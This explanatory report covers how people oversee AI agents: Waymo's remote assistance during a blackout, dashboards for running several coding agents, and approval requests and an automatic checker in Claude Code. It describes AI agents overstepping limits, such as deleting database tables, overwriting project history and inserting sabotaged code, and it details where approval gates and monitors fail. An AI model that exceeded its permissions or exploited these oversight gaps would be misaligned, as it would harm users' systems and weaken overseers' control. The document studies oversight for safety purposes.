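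In this example, the trouble starts when each car sends more than 2.8 requests an hour. Months of ordinary days would give managers little warning, since they would see about 50 requests a minute and might conclude they had too many staff. This mistake is easier to make with a larger fleet, because random variation is proportionally smaller with 20,000 cars than with 3,000. The company can therefore manage a normal day with fewer spare staff per car, which leaves fewer per car when one event affects the whole fleet.

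Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment. They matter less for robotaxis, because a robotaxi sends a request for help when it is uncertain, but that request can still wait in a queue.

The public figures do not fully explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, 70 assistants could have handled the day's requests in 50 minutes. Perhaps the requests came within a short period, or answers took much longer than usual because the streets were crowded. Waymo also sends each request only to assistants certified for that type of question, so fewer than 70 may have been able to help. Waymo has not explained why the trouble began at about 17:00, five hours after the first lights went dark. The sun set around then and the streets were congested, and either could have made the cars less certain.

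### One cause behind hundreds of questions

A remote assistant who opens a request sees one dark traffic light, and the next request may be about a blocked road in Phoenix. Seventy assistants could each answer several questions about dark lights correctly, while the queue kept growing, without any of them realising that a third of San Francisco had no power.

A fleet-level view would show all the requests on one map and count them by type. If, hypothetically, 350 of 400 waiting requests concerned dark traffic lights in the same part of San Francisco, a supervisor could see that one power cut probably caused all 350. The count supports level 1 awareness, and recognizing the common cause is level 2. Level 3 would be forecasting that, at the present rate, cars will soon be waiting ten minutes for an answer.

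The supervisor could then make one decision for all the cars, such as letting them cross ordinary unlit traffic lights in that area without contacting remote staff, or having Waymo stop sending cars there or bring them back while traffic was still moving. This is similar to grouping a plant's alarms under the pump that caused them, except that here one answer also covers the whole group.

Waymo has since made changes of this kind. A sudden rise in requests from cars about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Waymo told the city that it had also begun ranking operational problems by urgency and had given its hotline staff more training. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo also improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had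 added.

The new alert covers only one type of request, and the next event may not be a power cut. KQED reported that Waymo's cars were involved in another traffic breakdown in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor then asked for tighter state rules. An alert for a sudden rise in any type of request would cover more cases but also produce more false alarms.

By 15:00 on 20 December, Waymo was recalling cars because its own buildings had lost power, so somebody there knew about the power cut two hours before the requests surged. Nobody seems to have projected that dark traffic lights would lead to a queue of requests that the assistants could not clear. This is partly a guess, because Waymo's filing does not describe what its managers expected that afternoon.

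Deciding early matters because the same instruction achieves less if it is given later. Suspending the service at 17:55 prevented new rides but did not free the cars already stuck at junctions. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Certain cars therefore had to move before the rest could. A remote assistant who takes requests in order of arrival may tell a car to go while the one in front is still waiting for an answer. A map of the whole fleet could show which car to free first.

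### One wrong answer for every car

A single decision for the whole fleet can also spread a mistake to every car. Markey's office describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A wrong instruction for a whole region could affect hundreds of cars before anyone noticed.

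Suppose assistants answer 7,000 separate questions, one for each crossing, and get 1% of them wrong. They make about 70 mistakes, scattered over the city and the day. If one answer covers all 7,000 crossings and has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of mistakes is still 70, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 7,000. Separate answers are safer if many simultaneous mistakes would do more harm than the same number spread out.

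The chance of error need not stay at 1%, however. Seven thousand answers at 30 seconds each take 58 hours. Three experienced people could spend 20 minutes each on a single decision to replace those answers and still save 57 hours, and they could reverse the decision if the first few crossings went badly.

A rule that cars should treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops would also need exceptions. On 20 December, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where cars should follow the officer instead. It would be safer to apply the rule only when a car detects no officer or fire engine, try it on a few cars first, and let it expire unless somebody renews it. Cars that do detect one could still ask for help, and the assistants would have more time for them.

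A fleet-wide decision was not really avoidable either, because the cars already shared a rule to stay where they were while waiting for confirmation. That is cautious for one car at a quiet junction, but with hundreds of cars in a blacked-out city, it held up ambulances and buses.

### The rules of 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Local emergency officials can now declare an area off limits, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the officials' message, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This allows someone outside the company to make one decision for many cars.

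The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes two other changes. From 1 July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, using staff who have "situational awareness of the autonomous vehicle". Staff could meet that requirement by knowing about one car and nothing about the 50 stuck around it. Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised in traffic, and whether several of their cars did so at once. The reporting rule covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, so it would have left out more than 96% of the long stops in December.

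Another state law, Senate Bill 1246, followed on 30 September. It allows fines of up to $10,000 when driverless cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

Legislators had disagreed about staffing while considering the bill. One version, described by the California State Assembly, would have required a remote assistant or driver for every five robotaxis. For 3,000 cars that means 600 people, nearly five times as many as the hypothetical power cut requires. On an ordinary day in the same example, each would be busy 4% of the time, and people with so little to do tend to stop paying attention. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected to a still stricter ratio because it ignored how often cars need help. That is a fair criticism,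 but staffing for the average number of requests would repeat the problem of December. The number of cars that could need help at once is a more useful basis for staffing. A version of the bill published by CalMatters came closer to this by requiring enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions.

Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, co-author of the revised fan-out formula, called for federal rules and for backup remote operations during catastrophic failures. Backup staff would shorten the queue, but without a view of the whole fleet they would still answer the same question hundreds of times.

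### When every coding agent gets stuck at once

Several coding agents can also need help at once for the same reason. Suppose the five agents on the online shop use one password to reach a test copy of the customer database, and the password expires. The test agent reports 30 failed tests, the database agent cannot compare the old and new records, and the agent studying the slow search page reports that searches now return nothing. The developer may take these for three separate faults. Requests about dark traffic lights are easier to group, because they share a label and each has a place on the map. To group the agents' problems, the display would have to show that all three agents failed while connecting to the same database.

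Agents built on the same AI model may also make the same mistake without an outside event triggering it, much as all the robotaxis shared the rule about waiting. If one agent misreads an ambiguous instruction, the others may well misread it in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Once the developer has found the common cause, they can make a single decision for all the agents. Pausing them until someone renews the password delays the work by a few minutes, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Telling them all to skip the failed step and carry on is riskier. It might be harmless for the search agent, but the database agent would skip the comparison that protects the customer records. The developer therefore needs less certainty to pause the whole fleet than to let it continue. Pausing was a harder choice for Waymo, because a stopped car can block an ambulance.

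## Developers running several coding agents at once

A developer running several coding agents has to keep each agent's unfinished work in mind and return to it after thinking about something else. An agent's next question may follow from the developer's last answer, whereas a remote assistant for robotaxis can answer a question and forget the car.

Each agent usually runs in its own session, a separate conversation in a terminal window or browser tab. The developer types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs tests, logging its actions in the window. When it stops, the developer has code changes to check and often a question to answer. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this work at Microsoft. The researchers interviewed 14 developers in June 2026, then built a supervision tool and tested it with 16 developers in August.

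### How many agents people run

Eight of the 14 developers usually ran three sessions at once. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who handed small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. They estimated that parallel sessions made up 45% of their coding and single sessions with an agent made up 49%. Most had started running parallel sessions because they were tired of waiting for one agent to finish.

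Long and colleagues had invited developers with extensive experience of running more than two sessions in parallel, so three was close to the lowest answer they could expect. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* covers a wider group, using 30 days of activity records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At their busiest, 84% of users had one or two agents working, 11.4% had three, and 4.7% had four or more. Several agents were working at once for only 6.1% of the active time. Even users who reached four or more had a single agent working for over 80% of their active time.

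The records leave out agents from other companies and any helpers that an agent starts within its own session. They also do not measure how many agents a person can oversee. Few people run more than four at once, but that doesn't mean nobody can, and some of the developers at Microsoft had done so. The description of Tessl's podcast with Jellyfish's head of research, *Why Developers Hit a Wall at 4 AI Agents* (2026), nonetheless refers to a "hard ceiling" of four for experienced engineers.

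Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the agents Anthropic employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio excludes fleets that run entirely by themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing. Its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) report on the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

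Most people do far less of this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, and only 5% were mainly for testing code or orchestrating other agents. The two studies classify sessions differently, so comparing 5% with 22% gives only a rough idea of how unusual Anthropic is.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of session time waiting for a person. This may help explain why Jellyfish found so few agents working simultaneously. If five sessions each wait 80% of the time, only one is working on average, even though the developer has to keep track of all five.

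Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Hochstein objects in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that they never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A company that treats the 80% as waste may push its staff to answer faster and with less thought.

None of these figures measures how much attention a person gives each agent, which is hard to infer from records. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates working time by adding up the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. A developer who writes to three agents in the same window is counted as working for ten minutes, not thirty. But the method leaves out windows in which the developer only reads logs, and reading is a large part of an overseer's work.

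### More text than anyone can read

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the agent responded to each message from a person with an average of ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 2,400 words of output. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so the output from one message takes about ten minutes to read. A typical session has about four such messages.

| Person's apparent expertise in the task | Agent's actions per message | Words of output | Minutes to read |
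|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 600 | 2.5 |
| Average of all sessions | 10 | 2,400 | 10 |
| Expert | 12 | 3,200 | 13 |

Long and colleagues quote the figures for experts as if they applied to any task. This matters for oversight because experts are best able to judge the output and also receive the most of it.

Agents write much faster than people read. According to a study that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, whereas an average adult reads about 5.3. One agent writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads, and three agents at once write about 19 to 26 times as fast. Code takes longer to read than prose. According to a rougher estimate, from a blog post they cite, agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute and a focused person reads 20 to 40.

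These speeds exaggerate the backlog because agents also spend time running tests and waiting. Wilmers and colleagues instead start from the amount that agents actually wrote, and calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read it all.

Developers don't need to read everything their agents write, but it is hard to know what to skip. Suppose the agent moving the online shop's customer records writes 2,400 words, nearly all of them about routine copying. In one sentence, it reports that it treated customers who share an email address as duplicates and merged them. Some of them are couples with separate orders. A developer who skims the log will probably miss that sentence, and Long and colleagues cite research showing that developers often skim or ignore long logs.

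### What developers miss

All 14 developers told Long and colleagues that coordinating and monitoring sessions took real effort. They lost track of which session was working on which feature, and they kept discovering agents that had been waiting for an answer nobody had given. Four kinds of event usually made them step in:

- the agent finished
- the agent asked for clarification
- an error occurred
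- a step took far longer than expected, such as a two-minute deployment that had passed ten minutes

Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but they were also the events that the developers most reliably missed.

All four events occur only when work has ended, stopped or slowed down, so the list misses an agent that is steadily building the wrong thing. Such an agent, like the database agent that merged the couples' accounts, would trigger none of them until it reported that it had finished.

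### Five practices for running agents in parallel

Long and colleagues grouped the developers' ways of coping into five practices: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. The initials spell PILOT.

Before starting the agents, developers split a large goal into small tasks and commonly picked one to watch closely while the others ran in the background. They then gave each agent the relevant files, the constraints and a definition of success. Nine of the 14 developers had written reusable instructions to avoid repeating themselves.

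Developers isolated their agents to stop them interfering with each other. Eleven developers divided the work so that no two agents would work on the same output, and some gave each agent its own copy of the code. Two were more cautious and kept their agents on separate projects. Another let agents overlap and resolved the conflicts afterwards, but a colleague who had worked that way found it took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

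Giving each agent a separate copy of the code keeps agents from overwriting each other's files, but it can hide conflicts. If the two agents in conflict over the payment library each worked in their own copy, both sets of tests could pass, and the fault would appear only when the developer combined the copies.

Logging meant keeping notes outside the agents' windows. Seven developers kept text files of decisions and results, which they could read themselves and give to the next agent. One kept a file for each task with the plan, the attempts so far and the remaining work.

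Ten developers arranged their screens so that they could see every agent session at a glance, but the windows became so small that details were easy to miss. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them. Developers in both groups often missed an update when they turned away, even briefly.

The developers mostly improvised when deciding which agent to deal with first. They clicked from window to window and watched for a moving symbol to stop. For long tasks, some built their own signals, such as a check for new files.

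### Returning to a session

A developer who goes back to an agent has to recover the context of its work. One developer told Long and colleagues that, after concentrating on another window, they could neither remember nor find what they had told the agent in the first window.

Developers seem to find it harder to recover the reasons for an agent's decisions than to recall finished work. Before their experiment, Long and colleagues asked the 16 participants about their usual difficulties. Eleven struggled to recall what they had already accomplished, and 15 had trouble reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions. A log that lists only finished steps would not explain those decisions.

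Switching less often saves time but leaves agents waiting longer. If recovering the context takes three minutes, a developer who answers each question as it arrives and switches ten times an hour spends half the hour recovering context. Visiting each of the five agents once an hour would reduce that to 15 minutes, but an agent that stopped just after its visit would wait nearly an hour for the next one.

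### How ParallelPilot works

Long and colleagues turned the five practices into ParallelPilot, a web application that runs beside a developer's existing coding tools. It has three parts, all of which use AI models.

The first is a planning page. The developer pastes in the tasks, and a model looks for any that would change the same file or need another task's result, then proposes which agents should do what, and in what order. For the online shop, it might flag that the payment repair depends on the new library and should wait for it. The developer can edit the plan before starting the agents.

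A logger records each session at three levels of detail: the raw record, a medium-length account of changes and decisions, and a brief summary. A developer returning to a session can start with the summary and read the more detailed versions if something looks wrong.

The third part is a dashboard that shows each task as a card and updates about every 2.5 seconds. A blue card means the agent is running, and a green card means it reports that it has finished. When the agent needs attention, its card turns yellow, blinks and shows the agent's question, which the developer answers in the agent's own window. The developer must still confirm any task that an agent reports as finished.

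A model writes the summaries and decides which agents need help, so the dashboard can also be wrong. A mistaken blue card would mislead the developer much as the dead log feed did, and checking when the card was last updated would not reveal the mistake.

### What changed in the experiment

Each of the 16 participants worked on two small software projects, a dating app and a shopping app, one with ParallelPilot and the other without. Long and colleagues varied the order and which project used the tool. Each project had six tickets, which are written descriptions of changes to make. Two tickets affected the same file, two depended on each other, and two were independent. Participants had 20 minutes per project.

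Without ParallelPilot, participants used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. They could use more than one agent by opening several sessions, and could also ask Copilot for a plan, make separate copies of the code and keep notes.

The table shows the main results. Ratings run from 1 to 7, and the last column adjusts for the number of comparisons.

| Measure | Without | With | Statistically significant? |
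|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly missed |
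| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |
| Felt confident delegating without watching | 4.06 | 4.63 | No |

Participants completed tickets at a 63% higher rate with ParallelPilot. Part of the increase came from people who ran out of time without the tool, since only eight participants finished all six tickets without it, compared with 14 with it. Those who finished all six both times took 12.4 minutes with ParallelPilot and 15.9 without, so they were about 28% faster with it. They were probably the more skilled participants, so 28% may be too low for everyone else, but it gives an idea of how much the 63% figure depends on the participants who were struggling.

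Participants also found switching between sessions less disruptive, with the average rating falling from 4.50 to 2.69. Fourteen of the 16 preferred ParallelPilot to their usual setup.

### Why participants felt no more in control

Participants felt much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but no better at correcting it. Long and colleagues attribute this to the difference between knowing when to intervene and knowing how. A yellow card shows the developer that the database agent needs attention. To correct the agent, the developer needs to understand how it has been matching customers, which a one-line summary is unlikely to explain.

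The awareness ratings fit this explanation. Ratings for awareness of the agents' status and overall progress rose most, by about 2.6 points each, while the rating for knowing what each agent was working on rose by only 1.06. One participant said they would pay less attention to each agent and more to overall progress with the tool. In Endsley's terms, the dashboard mostly improved level 1 awareness, but redirecting an agent requires level 2.

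ParallelPilot may also have removed work that helped people understand what their agents were doing. Two participants said that reconstructing each agent's work by hand had fixed it in their memory. Another described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation." This resembles the out-of-the-loop problem, but a few interview comments are weak evidence for it, and air traffic controllers lost much of their flight-strip work without apparent harm. Probably only some bookkeeping helps people understand, and nobody has yet worked out which kinds do for coding agents.

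The dashboard may also have encouraged people to keep going. One participant felt less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely when they could see the next step of the plan.

With 16 people, the experiment could have missed real but modest improvements. Confidence in delegating without watching rose by more than half a point, which might be significant in a larger group. The rating for successful interventions barely changed. Clear tickets and a 20-minute limit may also have given participants few occasions to redirect an agent, which would make the experiment a weak test of whether the tool helps them do it.

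### How much the experiment can show

The awareness scores are all self-ratings, so the rise from 3.63 to 6.19 does not establish that participants noticed more. Self-ratings were a poor guide to the awareness of air traffic controllers who monitored heavy traffic. The researchers could have used a freeze-probe test after ten minutes to ask participants which agents were waiting. They could also have timed how long agents waited for answers, without interrupting anyone.

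ParallelPilot also did much of the planning, so its dashboard may not explain the faster work. Participants whose coordination ratings improved most tended to have the largest gains in tickets completed, whereas better monitoring ratings were associated with feeling more efficient. Long and colleagues treat these links as preliminary, but a good plan may have produced the extra output, while the dashboard mainly made participants feel in control.

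Participants also watched a five-minute video about the tool and the five practices before using ParallelPilot, but had no equivalent lesson for the other condition, so some of the benefit may have come from the advice. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking the agent which tasks would change the same file. That would have reduced the tool's measured benefit, and it suggests that developers can get part of the benefit without the tool.

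The twenty-minute tasks were too short to test how well people recover context. No participant had to resume work after lunch, or work out on Thursday why an agent had changed something on Monday. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the short tasks may underestimate the effort this takes.

A more serious omission is code review, which participants did not have to do. The researchers checked that the code contained the changes participants had reported, but they did not measure how well participants understood the code or could verify it. If reviewing each ticket properly took five minutes, participants would on average finish 4.19 tickets in about 37 minutes without the tool and 5.69 in about 42 minutes with it. The gain would shrink from 63% to about 20%.

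Review already appears to be the weak point. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor gave explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. According to Tessl, teams using AI are producing twice as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), but the acceptance rate for AI-generated ones has fallen from 80% to 60%. A tool that helps people produce more changes without helping them judge those changes could make both problems worse.

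The participants worked for the company whose researchers built the tool, and they knew when they were using it. Both facts could have made their ratings more favorable, but are less likely to explain the extra tickets. Fifteen of the 16 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel, so developers who have already built their own dashboards and habits may gain less.

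### Six weeks with research agents

Overseeing agents for weeks raises problems that cannot arise in a 20-minute task. *Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems*, a paper by Kitano, Carlson and colleagues for a workshop at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes a dashboard for people overseeing a group of research agents. According to Long and colleagues, three agents worked concurrently during a six-week deployment, which added to the burden of oversight, and users could not manage the amount of information. Kitano and Carlson's team responded by sorting the system's records into categories so that people could make sense of them.

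Sorting has an advantage over summarising because it keeps the original record. A summary of the database move might leave out the merged accounts, but a category for "decisions about customer data" would lead the developer to them if the software recognised the merge as a decision. The developer would still have to read everything in the category.

The developers at Microsoft often ran three agents at once, a small number, without a special tool. Research may be harder to follow than coding because it has fewer clear endpoints, such as a failed test, and a fruitless line of inquiry can look like progress for days.

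More monitoring support can help when people use agents for longer. Long and colleagues also cite three week-long deployments of DoubleAgents, a tool whose agents help people organise events. In these deployments, such support saved time and reduced the effort of reviewing the agents' work, even for experts.

### Short waits and the decisions agents make

Developers often start a second agent because they are waiting for the first. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked at what else people could do with that time. They interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, including software engineers, designers and researchers. Participants could not predict how long a wait would last. They felt that staying to watch wasted time, and the agent's log was often too dense to follow, but when they left they tended to stay away longer than they intended. One participant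 reported missing the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it.

Leaving an agent to work does not completely free a person's attention, since the agent may finish, get stuck or ask something at any moment. Pu and colleagues describe this as monitoring two things at once, unlike the usual picture of an interruption, where someone puts one task down and picks it up later. By that reasoning, a developer who starts four more agents during a wait has five things to monitor but can look at only one at a time.

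Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the main agent's conversation. A second AI model reads the agent's work as it happens and lists ideas worth exploring and decisions the agent has made that the person never specified. The person can ask Sidecar questions or draft the next instruction, but nothing in the panel affects the main agent until the person sends it.

Sixteen people at a large technology company took part in a test of Sidecar. Half made short videos with an agent and half built small web applications, and each person did one task with Sidecar and one without. The researchers logged 119 waits, with a median length of a little over a minute.

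| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented, median rating out of 7 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants said that Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One said that in the task without Sidecar, they didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. ParallelPilot's four signals don't show these decisions. A status card would describe the database agent as running, while a list of its decisions could include the decision to merge accounts that share an email address.

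The results have some of the same weaknesses as ParallelPilot's. Tasks lasted about 15 minutes, the ratings were self-reported, and five people said novelty had made them more engaged. Time on the tab is also a poor measure of attention. One participant used a phone while the agent was on screen, which the browser would have recorded as staying with the agent. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so they were relying on a second model's account of the first's work.

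The doubled rating for mental demand is the main obstacle to using this approach with several agents at once. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking, but they also had to work to interpret the suggestions and relate them to what the agent was doing. One participant was still considering one suggestion when the next arrived. A designer without a coding background got questions about an algorithm she had deliberately left to the agent. These problems arose with a single agent, and four participants said they normally ran several.

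Pu and colleagues suggest that a future version could monitor several agents and show items only from those that most need attention. A developer could also choose in advance how much to see from each agent. In the online shop, it would make sense to list every decision about customer records, because wrongly merged accounts are hard to separate, but to show only the status of the agent writing tests.

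## Approval requests and the people who answer them

A list of an agent's decisions may not show the developer that it chose to merge some customer accounts until after the merge. An approval gate makes the agent stop before a risky action, show what it proposes to do and wait for a person to allow or refuse it. In practice people allow nearly everything, and in a large experiment most participants allowed a plainly dangerous command.

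### How an approval gate works

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. If the agent moving the online shop's customer records wanted to delete the old copies, this would happen:

1. The agent writes the command that deletes them.
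2. The software checks the command against its rules and finds that it needs permission.
3. The agent pauses, and the command appears in its window.
4. The developer allows it, refuses it, or allows all commands of that kind from now on.
5. The agent runs the command or looks for another way to do the job.

An approval request has two advantages over a log. It comes before the command can do damage, and the agent waits for an answer even if the developer hasn't noticed anything wrong. But the developer can judge the request only as well as they understand what the command will do.

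### What a request leaves out

A request shows one action from one agent. The conflict over the payment library, for example, would reach the developer as one request to install the new library and another, two minutes later, to edit the payment page. Both look sensible and neither shows its connection to the other, so the developer would allow both. In Endsley's terms, each request gives the developer a little level 1 awareness, but the developer has to rely on memory for levels 2 and 3.

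The text of a command may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that did what the user had asked but had other effects. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source code file with a comment, and the other deleted three tables from the database it updated. Claude Code's automatic checker allowed both, and a person reading the same few words would have had little reason to object.

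*Shall We Approve?* proposes running the command first in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and reporting what changed. For the second command, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was reason enough to refuse. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update. The reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, or roughly 150 words, while the raw records were 62.5 kilobytes, which would take a person about 40 minutes to read. The approver was an AI model, so these tests do not show how much such reports would help a person. A sandbox also cannot show some effects that matter, such as how a customer reacts to an email.

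The number of approval requests grows with the number of agents. If each agent asks for permission every five minutes, one agent produces 12 requests an hour and five produce 60. If answering a request properly takes 30 seconds, answering 60 takes half of the developer's hour. That rate of one request a minute is already higher than the rate of alarms that plant operators can comfortably handle.

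Some agents also hand parts of their work to subagents, which run in parallel. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that such work is no longer visible as a single thread of actions. A subagent takes its instructions from the main agent, so every task will appear authorised to anyone who checks only the subagent's record, even if the developer never asked for any of it.

### How people answer

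Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) published these figures from the company's records:

| What users do | Share |
|---|---|
| Refuse a request for permission | 3% of requests |
| Reject a plan that the agent presents for approval | 39% of plans |
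| Write a rule that lets some commands run without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Have at some time turned requests off, or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |
| Start with requests turned off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic regards the 97% approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, but when nearly all requests are harmless, an approval rate can hardly distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. If 990 of 1,000 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests, and someone who clicks "allow" without reading approves 100%.

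The contrast with plans is more informative, though it has more than one explanation. A plan gives a person something to judge because it shows where the work is going. But people also send plans back because they would prefer a different approach, and few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes much closer to measuring attention. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic checker, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had allowed. Testers refused six that auto mode would have let through.

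Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of it may be because people who click quickly answer more requests and so make up more of the late sample. Fatigue cannot be the main reason testers failed, because even early in a session they allowed about five out of six dangerous commands.

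Lack of interest may be a better explanation. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. A developer whose own customer records are at stake would probably do better, though it is hard to say how much better. Reviewing finished code is not a safe fallback either, since 94% of the developers in the sabotage experiment did not notice the sabotage.

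### Software that answers instead

Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks each risky action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer alternative. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

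The checker also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the missed cases, it recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A request to clean up a set of changes, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

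Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference may partly reflect different people doing different work. All of these results also support a product Anthropic sells. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for these reasons, at least for commands whose danger is plain from the text.

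Anthropic measured harm and blocked commands but did not measure what users knew about their agents. Users at least learn from a permission request that something is about to happen, and auto mode removes most of these requests. The remaining requests come after the checker has repeatedly blocked commands, so users have to judge the hardest cases when they know the least about the recent work, much as Bainbridge described for plant operators.

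Limiting what an agent can reach also reduces how often it has to ask for approval. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that let it change files in its own workspace but not use the network, permission requests fell by 84%. For the online shop, the developer might not give the test agent a password for the live customer database, so nobody would have to decide whether to let it in.

### Approving in advance and interrupting

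People were turning approval requests off long before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

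Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Users who approve every step can refuse a mistaken one and seldom need to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. The rise in interruptions therefore suggests that experienced users are still watching. Results inside the company fit this interpretation. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

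The same figures are compatible with complacency. An interruption does not always mean that someone caught an error. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the person had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the rise may also be corrections that users once made by refusing requests and now make by interrupting, because they no longer see the requests.

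Comparing the share of harmful actions that people stop in time under each strategy would settle the question, but nobody has published those figures. The experiment with paid testers suggests that experienced users lose little protection when they stop approving each step, but it does not show that interrupting protects them any better.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study from outside the company, examined real users' sessions with coding agents. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code they left to the agent. They more often waited until the agent had finished and then told it what was wrong. Waiting is fine when the mistake is easy to fix, such as a badly named function, but it is too late to prevent harm if the agent has deleted a table.

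An overseer also cannot count on the agent to raise its own doubts. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. But in *SWE-chat*, which covers tasks of all kinds, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it.

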